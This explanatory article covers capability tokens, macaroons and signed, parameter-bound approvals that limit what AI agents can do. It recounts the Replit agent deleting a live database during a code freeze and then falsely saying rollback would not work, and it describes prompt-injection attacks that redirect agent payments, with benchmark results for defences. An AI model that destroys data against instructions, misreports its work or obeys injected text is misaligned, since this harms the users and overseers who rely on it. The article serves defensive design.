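# Capability tokens and signed approvals for authorising AI agent actions

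## How agents come to act with a user's authority

Capability tokens and signed approvals are related ways to control what an AI agent may do on a person's behalf. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as paying a bill, deleting a file or sending an email. A capability token is data, usually signed, that lets its holder perform a stated action on a stated resource within stated limits. A signed approval is a server's authenticated record that a named person agreed to a specified action. In the designs described here, the server saves the details of the action before asking the person to approve it, and later executes the action from that saved copy, so nothing the model writes afterwards can change what is executed.

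Capability tokens and signed approvals both rest on operating-systems research that began in the 1960s. Programmers of shared computers had to let one program work for many users without letting any of them use the program's own permissions. Agents raise the same problem, which is harder to solve because they take their instructions from ordinary prose.

### From text to action

A language model produces text, so to pay an invoice it has to be connected by a developer to a program that can make payments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other code runs the operation.

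The developer first supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the tool's inputs. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool request in the model's output contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input object that fits the schema. In Anthropic's sequence, the developer's software then reads the name and input, runs the matching function and returns the result to the conversation, where the model uses it for its next output. An agent repeats this loop until the task is finished.

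A schema constrains only the form of a request. It can require an amount to be a number, but it cannot ensure that the bank account is the right one. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent permissions, separates four checks that software should make in order: whether it can interpret the fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this actor may request this effect, and whether a person accepted exactly this effect. A well-formed request to pay a real supplier can still fail the last two checks.

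The software around the model runs its tool calls, so it can also refuse them. The enforcement point is the code outside the model that every consequential tool call must pass through and that can reject the call. Covering every such call is the hard part. Many coding tools ask the user before running a risky command, but according to the UT Austin lecture, these prompts protect only the tool's own session. No prompt appears if a developer's pipeline calls an outside service directly, and nobody is there to answer one when a job runs unattended at night.

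The outside service, such as a bank or a database, receives a request with a credential (a password or an access key) and checks the credential. It never receives the conversation, including anything the user told the model about when to use the credential.

### The Replit case

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

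All of these were sentences for the model to read. The UT Austin lecture points out that the freeze was only a written instruction and the agent's credentials still worked. According to the lecture, one credential opened both the development and live databases, no code check rejected the destructive command, and no person saw the command before it ran.

Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent's explanations, which cited panic and a failure of judgment, deserve less weight because a model generates accounts of its own behaviour as it does any other text, without privileged access to the cause. The agent's claim that a rollback would not work proved false when Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack noted that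 Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation offers protection that a more strongly worded freeze instruction could not have, because an agent without a credential for the live database cannot delete it, whatever it outputs.

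### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection involves an attacker, unlike the incident with Lemkin's agent. The attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. An agent that handles email or invoices routinely reads text written by strangers, which reaches the model through the same channel as the user's request. A line of white text on a white page that tells the model to send the money elsewhere may be enough to redirect a payment.

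The damage depends on what the agent can reach. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. *Security Like It's 1977*, a 2026 post by the security company Semgrep, observes that a program connected to several such services has the combined powers of all of them, which might include file access from one and database queries or shell commands from others. An injected sentence in any source can then trigger any tool, since nothing limits a request that originated in an email to email tools. This is the worst case, and programs that withhold some tools or ask before each call are safer. The underlying fault, in which power from one source is used at the request of another, dates back almost fifty years.

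*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write files there. The billing file was in the same directory. One user named that file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

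The compiler was a confused deputy because it had the right to write to that file and used it for a user who did not. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and had no way to specify which one to use. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. Forbidding output to the system directory would have blocked people with legitimate files there, and a list of sensitive file names would have needed updating with every new one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon proved to need more than two.

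A prompt-injected agent with broad credentials might use the company's bank login to send money to an account number it took from a stranger's document. The computer scientist Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes the permission the stranger lacks from the authority the stranger gains. Permission is what a program may do directly, while authority covers every effect it can bring about, including through others. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but he has authority over it because Alice has permission and writes whatever he asks. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose invoices can steer an accounts agent has authority over the company's bank account, even though no administrator granted the supplier a permission.

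### Ambient authority and object capabilities

The compiler went wrong because it relied on what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system decides based on the account the program runs under. The name and the right to use it come from different sources, and the system combines them without checking whether they belong together.

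A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to give, and typing the file's name would not help because names would no longer open files.

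Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper on computers that run many programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to an object and specifies the permitted actions, such as reading a block of memory but not writing to it. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list. According to Levy's *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such machines, a program could start a subordinate program with an empty list and then copy in only capabilities that it held itself.

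Miller's thesis states the general rules for what he calls the object-capability model. Programs interact only by sending messages along references they hold, and a program, call it Bob, can come to hold a reference to a resource, Carol, in four ways:

1. By initial conditions: Bob already refers to Carol when the system under study begins.
2. By parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to her.
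3. By endowment: Alice, who already refers to Carol, creates Bob and gives him the reference at birth.
4. By introduction: Alice refers to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

Bob can get a reference only in these four ways. He cannot guess one or build one from a description, so all access derives from earlier access. An engineer can therefore work out the most that Bob could ever reach by tracing who can pass what to whom. For an agent, this means that reading an account number in an email does not give it a means of paying that account.

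This approach has two limits. The first is that capabilities passed between companies are usually signed data, which any holder can copy to anyone else, so the object-capability rules about who can pass what to whom no longer hold by themselves. The second is specific to language models. Miller and his co-authors warn that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy, because safety depends on keeping each capability tied to its purpose. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer would have fixed that tie in code. In an agent, the model's output selects which capability to use, and injected text can influence the selection. Narrow capabilities therefore limit what a hijacked agent can do, but it can still misuse those it holds. An agent that pays invoices must have some power to pay, which is why designers add a person's approval for the particular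 payment.

### Invoice 731

A payment example shows where such an approval helps. A company runs an accounts agent that can read the company mailbox, look up suppliers in the ledger and request bank transfers through a payment tool. An employee asks it to pay invoice 731 from a supplier, for EUR 4,180.00, to account A. The correct tool call names the payment function and gives the invoice number, amount, currency and account A. Account B belongs to an attacker and should not appear in the call.

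The UT Austin lecture sorts actions by how serious and how reversible they are. Reading can run automatically, emails and published grades need a person's exact approval, and destroying data calls for two people or an emergency procedure. A bank transfer belongs at least with the emails and the grades. It can go wrong at any of these points:

1. The invoice is a forgery, or an attacker has altered a genuine one to show account B.
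2. The agent misreads it, taking 4,180.00 for 41,800.00, or follows hidden text in the document.
3. The ledger entry for the supplier is out of date, or someone has tampered with it.
4. The model writes a tool call that does not match what it read.
5. The approver sees a summary that differs from the tool call, such as "pay invoice 731" with no account shown.
6. The approver clicks without checking, or has no right to approve payments of this size.
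7. Something changes after the approval: the parameters, the supplier's bank details, or the invoice itself, which a colleague has meanwhile paid by hand.
8. The software sends the transfer twice because the first attempt timed out.
9. The bank does something that the parameters did not mention, such as deducting a fee, so that the supplier receives less than the invoice amount.
10. The agent reports a payment that never went through, much as Replit's agent gave a false report about the rollback.

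A careful server can do a lot about the seventh and eighth points. A forged invoice is much harder for it to detect, because forged and genuine invoices can lead to equally well-formed requests.

### Digests, keys and nonces

To protect the payment between approval and transfer, a server needs to recognise the approved action when it comes back. Four standard tools help with this, including digests and message authentication codes (MACs). A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed with a public function such as SHA-256. Changing 4,180.00 to 4,180.01 produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Matching digests therefore show that two pieces of data are the same, but not who produced them, since anyone can compute a digest. Because "4180.00" and "4,180.00" give different digests, systems first put parameters into a canonical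 form, a single agreed way of writing them. A MAC is a tag computed from the data and a secret key. A valid tag shows that someone holding the key made it for exactly this data. If the approval server and the payment service share the key, either could have made the tag, so the tag cannot settle a dispute between them over which one did.

A public-key signature avoids that difficulty by using a private key to sign and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the private key signed the data. It does not show that the key's owner read the data or that no thief had the key, and a signature on data naming account B is as valid as one on data naming account A. Signatures also do not prevent copying. Miller and his co-authors discuss a certificate system called SPKI, in which altering a certificate invalidates its signature but the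 holder can pass perfect copies to anyone. A copied approval for invoice 731 would likewise pass the signature check a second time. The usual defence is a nonce, a value that the server accepts only once. The server puts the nonce in the signed data, records it at first use and rejects it afterwards. A nonce does not show who wrote a message or whether its contents are right, and it prevents repeats only while the server keeps its record of used values.

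## What a capability token contains and how it is checked

On a capability operating system, a program refers to a capability by its position in a list that the system protects. If a program sends the number three to another program, the recipient gains no access, because the number now refers to the third capability in the recipient's own list. This protection works only while one operating system or language runtime controls both programs. A company's agent and the company's bank share neither, so any capability passed between them must be sent as text.

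Miller and colleagues retell a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert that shows what can go wrong when capabilities can travel as data. Alice works at a low security level and Bob at a high one. Bob may read low files but not write to them, so he cannot leak secrets downwards. Alice has a capability to write to a low file, and she stores a copy of it in that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability and can now write secrets where anyone at Alice's level can read them. Most capability systems prevent this by treating reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations.

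A language model treats a token in its context as ordinary text, so it can repeat the token in an email, a log or a web address. An attacker can inject an instruction telling it to do so.

### Bearer tokens, bound tokens and handles

A bearer token works for whoever presents it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Web cookies and most access keys are bearer tokens. Designers of agent systems have two main defences against the use of stolen tokens, which they often combine.

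One defence against token theft is to bind the token to its holder's key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens that name both the issuer and the agent entitled to use them. A service that receives such a token can send the agent a random string to sign, then check the signature against the agent's public key. A thief who has only the token cannot produce that signature.

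The defence fails if the private key is also in the model's context. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore put the key in a wallet, a separate process that signs on request and never releases it. They recommend that every refusal from the wallet look the same, because a hijacked agent could otherwise learn the wallet's rules by probing it. They also suggest that the wallet send its signed proof directly to the service and tell the agent only whether the check passed. They propose this design but report no experiments.

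The other defence is to keep the credential out of the model's reach. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker, a program that holds the passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf for web requests and remote logins. The agent receives capabilities tied to its session. In such a design the model needs to see only a handle, such as the label "payment-1", which the broker looks up in a table for that session. The label is useless outside the session, much as a position in one program's capability list is useless to another program.

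*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker of about 160 lines of Python, which issues short-lived tokens bound to their holders and checks them without calling a model. The four attacks tested were a confused deputy, token theft and replay, privilege escalation, and a compromised sub-agent. All four succeeded against the default agent software and failed against the broker. The paper uses its own scenarios, so the result is better evidence that the checks work as designed than that attackers cannot get around them. The broker also does not stop a hijacked agent from using the permissions it has been granted.

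### Issue, presentation and verification

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a fresh token for each tool call. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools passes the request to a policy engine, which issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

- the system has not isolated the agent for earlier misbehaviour;
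- the requested capability is in the catalogue;
- sensitive arguments have an acceptable source;
- the policy allows the declared intent for this capability;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent already holds any prerequisite capabilities in this session;
- the new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

The token is a tuple of thirteen fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

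Here j identifies the token, u the agent, a the action, r the resource, i the declared intent and s the session. θ is the trust score when the token is issued, q the time of issue, e the expiry and b the number of calls allowed. P lists the prerequisites, G lists the groups that determine forbidden combinations, and ρ points to the audit record of the decision. The policy engine signs these claims with a private key and encodes them as a JSON Web Token, a common text format for signed data.

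In the sample banking policy, the capability to send money lets the agent write to the account's transfers. It lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must first have obtained the capability to read the balance.

The agent sends the token with its call to a gateway, which acts as the enforcement point. The gateway verifies the signature, then checks the token's expiry, revocation status and remaining calls, the identity of the agent presenting it, and whether the call matches the token's action and resource. The gateway has to keep the count of remaining calls itself, because the signature covers only what was true when the token was issued and the count changes with use.

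The model writes the declared intent, so a hijacked model can declare "pay bill" while paying an attacker. Suresh and Gao rely instead on the source of the arguments. Their sample policy marks the recipient as sensitive, and the engine refuses a recipient supported only by untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. Account B, which appears only in an attacker's email, would fail this check.

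None of the thirteen fields holds the call's arguments. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, and the design then trusts the wrapper to send the same call to the gateway. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, put limits on the arguments into the token itself. Their capability is the tuple

c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)

where t is the tool, params the permitted parameters, scope the type of operation (read, write or execute), ttl the lifetime and σ the issuer's signature. Before each call, the enforcement layer checks that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments fall within params, that the operation falls within scope and that the capability has not expired. A capability of this kind could permit payments to account A only. However, the tuple names no holder and sets no limit on the number of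 uses, so an implementer would have to add both to stop a copied token or a repeated payment. Acharya and Gupta have neither built nor tested the design.

An attacker who cannot redirect a payment might still use AgentCap's trust score to stop the agent from paying anyone for a while, by planting an instruction that the engine will refuse. An agent starts at 0.8 by default, and each refused request multiplies its score by 0.7. One refusal therefore takes it to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for sending money. Each normal outcome then closes one per cent of the gap to 1, so the agent needs 79 of them to qualify again.

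### How a macaroon narrows

AgentCap's policy engine decides how narrow a token is when it issues the token. A holder may also want to narrow it later, for example before passing it to a less trusted program. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens, called macaroons, that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

The construction uses HMAC, a standard way of computing a message authentication code from a hash function. The issuing service chooses a secret key k and an identifier id, and computes an initial tag:

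s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

Each restriction then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions in order and only the last tag. Suppose a bank issues one to a company with the restriction "operation = transfer", which gives s₁. The company's software adds "amount ≤ EUR 5,000.00", which gives s₂, and then "recipient = account A", which gives s₃. The software then gives the agent the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃.

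When the agent presents the macaroon, the bank uses the identifier to find k, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃. It then checks the request against every restriction. A transfer of EUR 4,180.00 to account A passes.

To remove the last restriction, the agent would have to supply s₂, the tag for the shorter list. It has only s₃, and there is no practical way to compute s₂ from s₃ by reversing HMAC. Changing "account A" to "account B" fails for the same reason. The agent can add "recipient = account B" and compute a valid s₄, but the bank would then require both restrictions to hold, and no transfer has two different recipients. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal definitions of this kind of security and studies several constructions against them.

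The guarantee covers only the restrictions that were in place when the holder received the macaroon. The company's software has had access to s₂, so it can keep using the less restricted version, as can anyone who finds that version in a log.

A missing restriction also counts as permission. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Its older macaroons may not restrict operations, because reading was the only operation when they were issued, so the service has to refuse deletion unless a macaroon expressly allows it.

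Macaroons are bearer tokens by default, but a restriction can require the holder to sign a message with a particular private key. A restriction can also demand proof from another service. Suppose the company wants the bank to accept a macaroon only after a fraud-checking service has agreed. It works as follows:

1. The company's software chooses a new key and encrypts it, together with the condition to check, so that the fraud service can read both.
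2. It encrypts the same key under the macaroon's current tag. The bank can recompute that tag, so it can recover the key.
3. The holder sends the first package to the fraud service, which checks the condition and returns a second macaroon made with the new key.
4. The holder's software combines the tags of the two macaroons, which ties the proof to this macaroon, and sends both to the bank.

Without the last step, a dishonest service that received the proof could reuse it with another macaroon containing the same condition.

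Checking a macaroon's HMAC requires the key k, and anyone with k could also create a new macaroon with any restrictions they liked, so only the issuing service can verify one. Public-key signatures avoid this limit but take more computation. On the test server used in the macaroons paper, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. The difference matters less for an agent, which may wait seconds for its model to produce a tool call.

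### Delegation

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, which then needs a token of its own. In AgentCap, the delegating agent signs a child token that must satisfy this rule, where primes mark the child's values and d is the number of further delegations allowed:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The action and resource stay the same, the call budget and expiry cannot grow, and the remaining depth must shrink. Suppose a supervising agent delegates to a payments worker, which delegates in turn to a helper:

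| | Supervisor | Payments worker | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | write, bank transfers | write, bank transfers | write, bank transfers |
| Calls allowed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 | 10:00:20 | 10:00:20 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The helper's expiry can equal the worker's, but its depth cannot, so the helper can't delegate further. If the worker gave the helper three calls or an expiry of 10:00:25, the helper's token would be invalid, even though the supervisor's token allows both. When the helper makes a call, the gateway works back from the helper's token to the supervisor's. It checks each signature, each set of limits and whether any token in the chain has been revoked. It then verifies the supervisor's token against the policy engine's key.

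A budget here is a number of calls, so a transfer of EUR 41,800.00 uses one call, the same as a transfer of EUR 4,180.00. Because the action and resource cannot change, the supervisor cannot give the worker a token for account A alone.

In Subramanian and Sengupta's scheme, a delegated token can narrow both the budget and the permitted actions. In their example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a token with a budget of USD 5,000. Atlas then gives a flight agent called Skyway a token with a limit of USD 1,500 that lets it hold seats but not pay for them. The service therefore needs rules for which actions are lesser powers than others, such as holding a seat rather than buying one, and these rules differ between fields. AgentCap's rule needs only equality and number comparisons. Checking each child token against its parent does not limit the total that several children can spend, and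 advance approvals have the same problem.

### Expiry, revocation and confinement

Expiry limits the damage from a lost token without anyone having to notice the loss. Revocation ends a token early, but the service has to find out about it. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that if a service verifies tokens entirely offline, revocation becomes extremely hard or impossible. They describe three alternatives:

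- Tokens last about five minutes and agents must refresh them, so a revoked token can still work until its current period ends.
- The service checks every parent in the delegation chain, which takes longer as the chain grows.
- The issuer publishes an accumulator, a compact cryptographic summary of the tokens still valid, and each token carries evidence that it belongs to that set. The evidence stops working once the issuer removes the token, but the cryptography is complex to manage.

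Suppose the company in the payment example revokes the supervisor's token at 10:00:05. A gateway that checks the whole chain would refuse the helper's call at 10:00:06, but one that relies on expiry would accept it until 10:00:20. Neither gateway can recall a transfer that has already gone out.

Miller and colleagues argue that access given through a capability can be revoked, even though nobody else can take the capability itself away from a program that holds it. They are answering an old objection that such access is permanent. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol, and keep the control that switches it off. When she switches it off, Bob still has his reference, but neither he nor anyone he shared it with can use it to reach Carol. David Redell described this arrangement in 1974.

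The other classic objection is that capabilities cannot enforce confinement, meaning they cannot stop a program from passing its access on. Miller and colleagues reply with the rule of introduction, under which Alice can pass something to Bob only if she already has a reference to him. Withholding that reference keeps the two apart. Boebert's attack also fails if the system separates data channels from capability channels. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, traces the supposed proofs against capabilities to an analysis that considered only which objects can reach which others, and so overlooked that a forwarder can control access by how it handles the messages it receives.

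On the Cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that this defence "cheats a bit", because it relies on an extension to the capability model to answer each objection. The complaint is partly valid for tokens made of text. Miller and colleagues concede that both objections hold where capabilities behave like copyable keys, as SPKI certificates do.

Agent designers have to supply the extensions on their own servers. A broker serves as the forwarder, because deleting the broker's table entry for "payment-1" makes the handle useless to everyone. Binding a token to a key restores part of confinement by stopping a copy from working elsewhere, but the rightful holder can still become a confused deputy.

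### How AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks of prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. InjecAgent supplied another 1,054 attacked cases. Each model faced the same tasks and attacks with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
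|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Suresh and Gao also tested AgentCap on tasks with no attack, where it lowered the completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the drawback is that the policy refuses some legitimate work.

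The reduction in attacks is large, but the zeros should be read with some caution. Each figure comes from a single run. AgentCap's policies for AgentDojo were written from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions, whereas a company rarely has a complete list of the tasks its agent will receive. The policies were, however, frozen before testing and included no rules against particular attack texts. The attacks also came with the benchmarks, so the results do not show what an attacker who had studied AgentCap's policy could do.

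The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o suggest where such an attacker might start. Some only required the model to write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or passed the attacker's value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The benchmark runs also had all of AgentCap's checks enabled, so it is hard to tell how much the tokens contributed. A smaller test gives some indication, as AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler system with only an expiry and a call limit admitted eight calls before reaching its limit. This is consistent with how the attacks work, because a hijacked agent is still the token's rightful holder and usually acts well before the token expires. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the policy that decides whether to issue the token.

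### Permission without agreement

Even a well-designed policy only limits what the agent may do, so it can permit a mistaken action. Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay invoice 731 to account A, and the model misreads the amount as EUR 41,800.00. AgentCap's sample policy would allow the payment because the recipient comes from the employee's request, the intent is to pay a bill and the token allows one transfer. The policy protects the recipient but not the amount. A limit of EUR 5,000.00 in a macaroon would stop this payment, but would allow a mistaken payment of EUR 4,810.00.

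Subramanian and Sengupta do have Atlas show the user the complete trip and ask whether to book, once it has arranged all the holds. If the user agrees, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding seats and rooms and issues new ones for spending money, with more precise amounts. But Atlas writes those amounts, and injected text can steer Atlas. A hotel that follows the chain of tokens can confirm that the user authorised Atlas and that Atlas authorised the booking, but not that the user agreed to this room at this price. To confirm that, the hotel needs a record of the user's answer made by software that Atlas does not control.

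## Signed approval records and execution from stored parameters

In the travel example, a signed approval, which a server keeps as an approval record, would let the hotel check that the user had accepted this room at this price, without relying on figures Atlas wrote. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an agent's action. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

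Many common ways of asking for approval fail one of these conditions. If a person approves by typing "yes" in the agent's chat, anyone who can post there can approve too, possibly including the agent. A one-time code sent to the person's phone arrives by a separate route, but it isn't tied to a particular payment, so the agent can use it for a different one. Kodathala and colleagues point out that European rules for remote payments address this by requiring a code linked to the amount and the payee, which becomes invalid if either changes.

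### Prepare, bind, authorise, execute

The UT Austin lecture compares two ways to write an agent program. In the first, the developer gives the agent credentials for the live system and a goal, such as "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent chooses the targets, values and recipients as it runs, so nobody can review them in advance. In the second, which the lecture calls "prepare, bind, authorize, execute", the program first prepares an intent, a data object that specifies the exact action. It validates the intent, asks a person to approve the intent's digest, checks that the relevant facts have not changed since, and only then executes the action.

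Not every call needs the whole sequence. Applied to the accounts agent, the lecture's five tiers of seriousness and reversibility might look like this:

| Tier | Example | Default control in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read the mailbox or the ledger | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local and reversible | Edit a payment list in the agent's own workspace | Automatic, with a list of changes and a clean-up |
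| Shared and reversible | Save a draft payment that colleagues can see and delete | Notify people, and act under a stable identity |
| External and consequential | Send the transfer | Exact approval by a person |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete the supplier's payment history | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

Exact approval means consent to one action whose parameters are all fixed.

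### From proposal to payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), a server that sits between an agent and its tools and asks a person to approve consequential calls. A similar server would handle invoice 731 as follows:

1. The model proposes the payment in a tool call and may add an explanation. It controls every value at this stage, so an injected instruction can put account B in the call.
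2. The server validates the call and resolves names to identifiers. It looks up the supplier's name in the ledger and finds supplier S-204. ASU also refuses any argument that the tool's schema does not list. The model can still name the wrong supplier, but it cannot change how the server does the lookup.
3. The server stores the resolved parameters with their digest and returns only an opaque identifier, a label such as "ap-5c19". The model cannot edit the stored copy. It can make a new proposal, which creates a separate pending action.
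4. The server shows the stored parameters to a person, who approves or refuses. ASU serves this page directly to the person's phone. The model cannot change the stored values, although its explanation may still sway the person.
5. The server checks who answered and whether that person may approve the payment, then creates and authenticates the approval record. The model has neither the person's login nor the server's key.
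6. The model asks for execution by sending the identifier. It can delay this request, never make it, or send the identifier of a different approved payment.
7. The server checks the record, marks it as used and runs the stored copy. The model controls nothing at this step. It receives the result, which it may still report wrongly.

The lookup has to come before the approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a security report about approvals that went wrong because a symbolic link, which is a file name that points to another file, led to a different place from the one shown in the dialog. If the payment server looked up the supplier's account only at execution, a person could approve "pay supplier S-204" while the ledger showed account A, and the money could go to account B after someone edited the ledger.

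ASU's developers tested it in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap. ASU stopped every kind of substitution and replay they tried, while an approval that was not tied to particular parameters let them through every time. The developers also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove under stated assumptions that an approval covers only its own action and works only once. These results are what one would expect, since a server that runs its own copy does not need to read what the model writes later. But the protection starts only at the third step, so if the model proposed account B and the person approved it, the server will still use account B.

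### The record for invoice 731

The UT Austin lecture gives a sample intent for publishing a make-up quiz to one student. It lists the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times. It also contains a digest of the questions, so that nobody can swap them after approval, and two preconditions: the student has made no attempts and the quiz is still unpublished. An intent for the invoice could follow the same pattern:

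```
intent = {
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice_id": "731",
  "supplier_id": "S-204",
  "amount": "4180.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "recipient_account": "A",
  "invoice_file_sha256": "<digest of the invoice file>",
  "preconditions": {
    "invoice_paid": false,
    "supplier_details_version": 12
  }
}
```

The model can send only the invoice number and let the server take the amount and account from the ledger. If the model then misreads 4,180.00 as 41,800.00, the error doesn't affect the payment. A wrong ledger entry would still reach the approver.

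Once the person has agreed, the server creates the approval record:

```
approval = {
  "approval_id": "ap-5c19",
  "intent_sha256": "<digest of the intent>",
  "approver": "employee-17",
  "agent": "accounts-agent",
  "session": "session-88",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z",
  "nonce": "<random value>",
  "mac": "<tag over all the fields above>"
}
```

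The lecture's own record has the digest, the approver, the two times, 15 minutes apart, and the nonce. ASU also records the agent and the session. Each field prevents a particular substitution:

| Field | Substitution it prevents |
|---|---|
| Approver | A junior employee's approval in place of a manager's |
| Agent | Another agent using this agent's approval |
| Session | The same agent using the approval in a different conversation |
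| Tool (the intent's "operation") | The same invoice number sent to a function that cancels invoices |
| Parameter digest | Account B in place of account A, or a different amount |
| Issue time | An approval from before the approver lost the right to approve, in place of a current one |
| Expiry | Last month's approval in place of today's |
| Nonce | One approval in place of two, when the agent asks to pay twice |
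| Preconditions | An invoice that a colleague has since paid, in place of the unpaid one that the approver reviewed |

The intent includes the tool and the preconditions, so its digest covers them. The items in the last three rows work only if the server checks them again at execution.

The approver field is only as reliable as its source. The lecture's code takes the name from the login of the person who answered. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's servers, includes a sample approval function that accepts the approver's name as an argument, and a sample "Approve" button that sends the word "admin". A developer would presumably replace this code, but if they copied it unchanged, the log would contain whatever name the caller had sent.

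### The server's code

The following pseudocode leaves out error messages and logging:

```
propose(session, call):
    fields = check_schema(call)
    intent = resolve(fields)            # names become identifiers
    require policy_allows(session.agent, intent)
    id = new_random_id()
    save(id, intent, session, status = "pending")
    return id

approve(id, person):                    # only from the approver's login
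    p = load(id)
    require p.status == "pending"
    require may_approve(person, p.intent)
    record = new_record(id, person, p.session, digest(p.intent))
    record.mac = HMAC(key, canonical(record))
    save(id, record, status = "approved")

execute(id, session):
    p = load(id)
    require session == p.session
    require valid_mac(p.record)
    require digest(p.intent) == p.record.intent_sha256
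    require now < p.record.expires_at
    require preconditions_hold(p.intent)
    require change_status(id, "approved" -> "used")
    return bank.transfer(p.intent)
```

Suppose the approver agrees to a payment to account A, and the model then reads an email claiming that the supplier has moved to account B. The model can write "account B" in its next message, but the execute function takes only an identifier and a session, so the transfer still goes to account A. If the model instead proposes a new payment to account B, the server creates a new pending action, which a person must approve or reject. The agent must have no other route to the bank, such as the company's bank login, because it could use that to bypass the server.

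The server checks the digest, even though it wrote the stored copy itself, to protect against someone who can write to the database but does not have the key. That person could change the stored account to B, but the intent would no longer match the digest in the record, and they could not compute a valid tag for a new record.

### Canonical form

A digest depends on the exact bytes, and JSON, the text format used in these examples, allows many ways to write the same data. Both of these lines describe the same payment:

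```
{"amount":4180.0,"currency":"EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4180.00}
```

The keys are in a different order and the second amount has an extra zero that doesn't change its value, so the SHA-256 digests are different. A server that compared the digests would reject the payment even though nobody had changed it.

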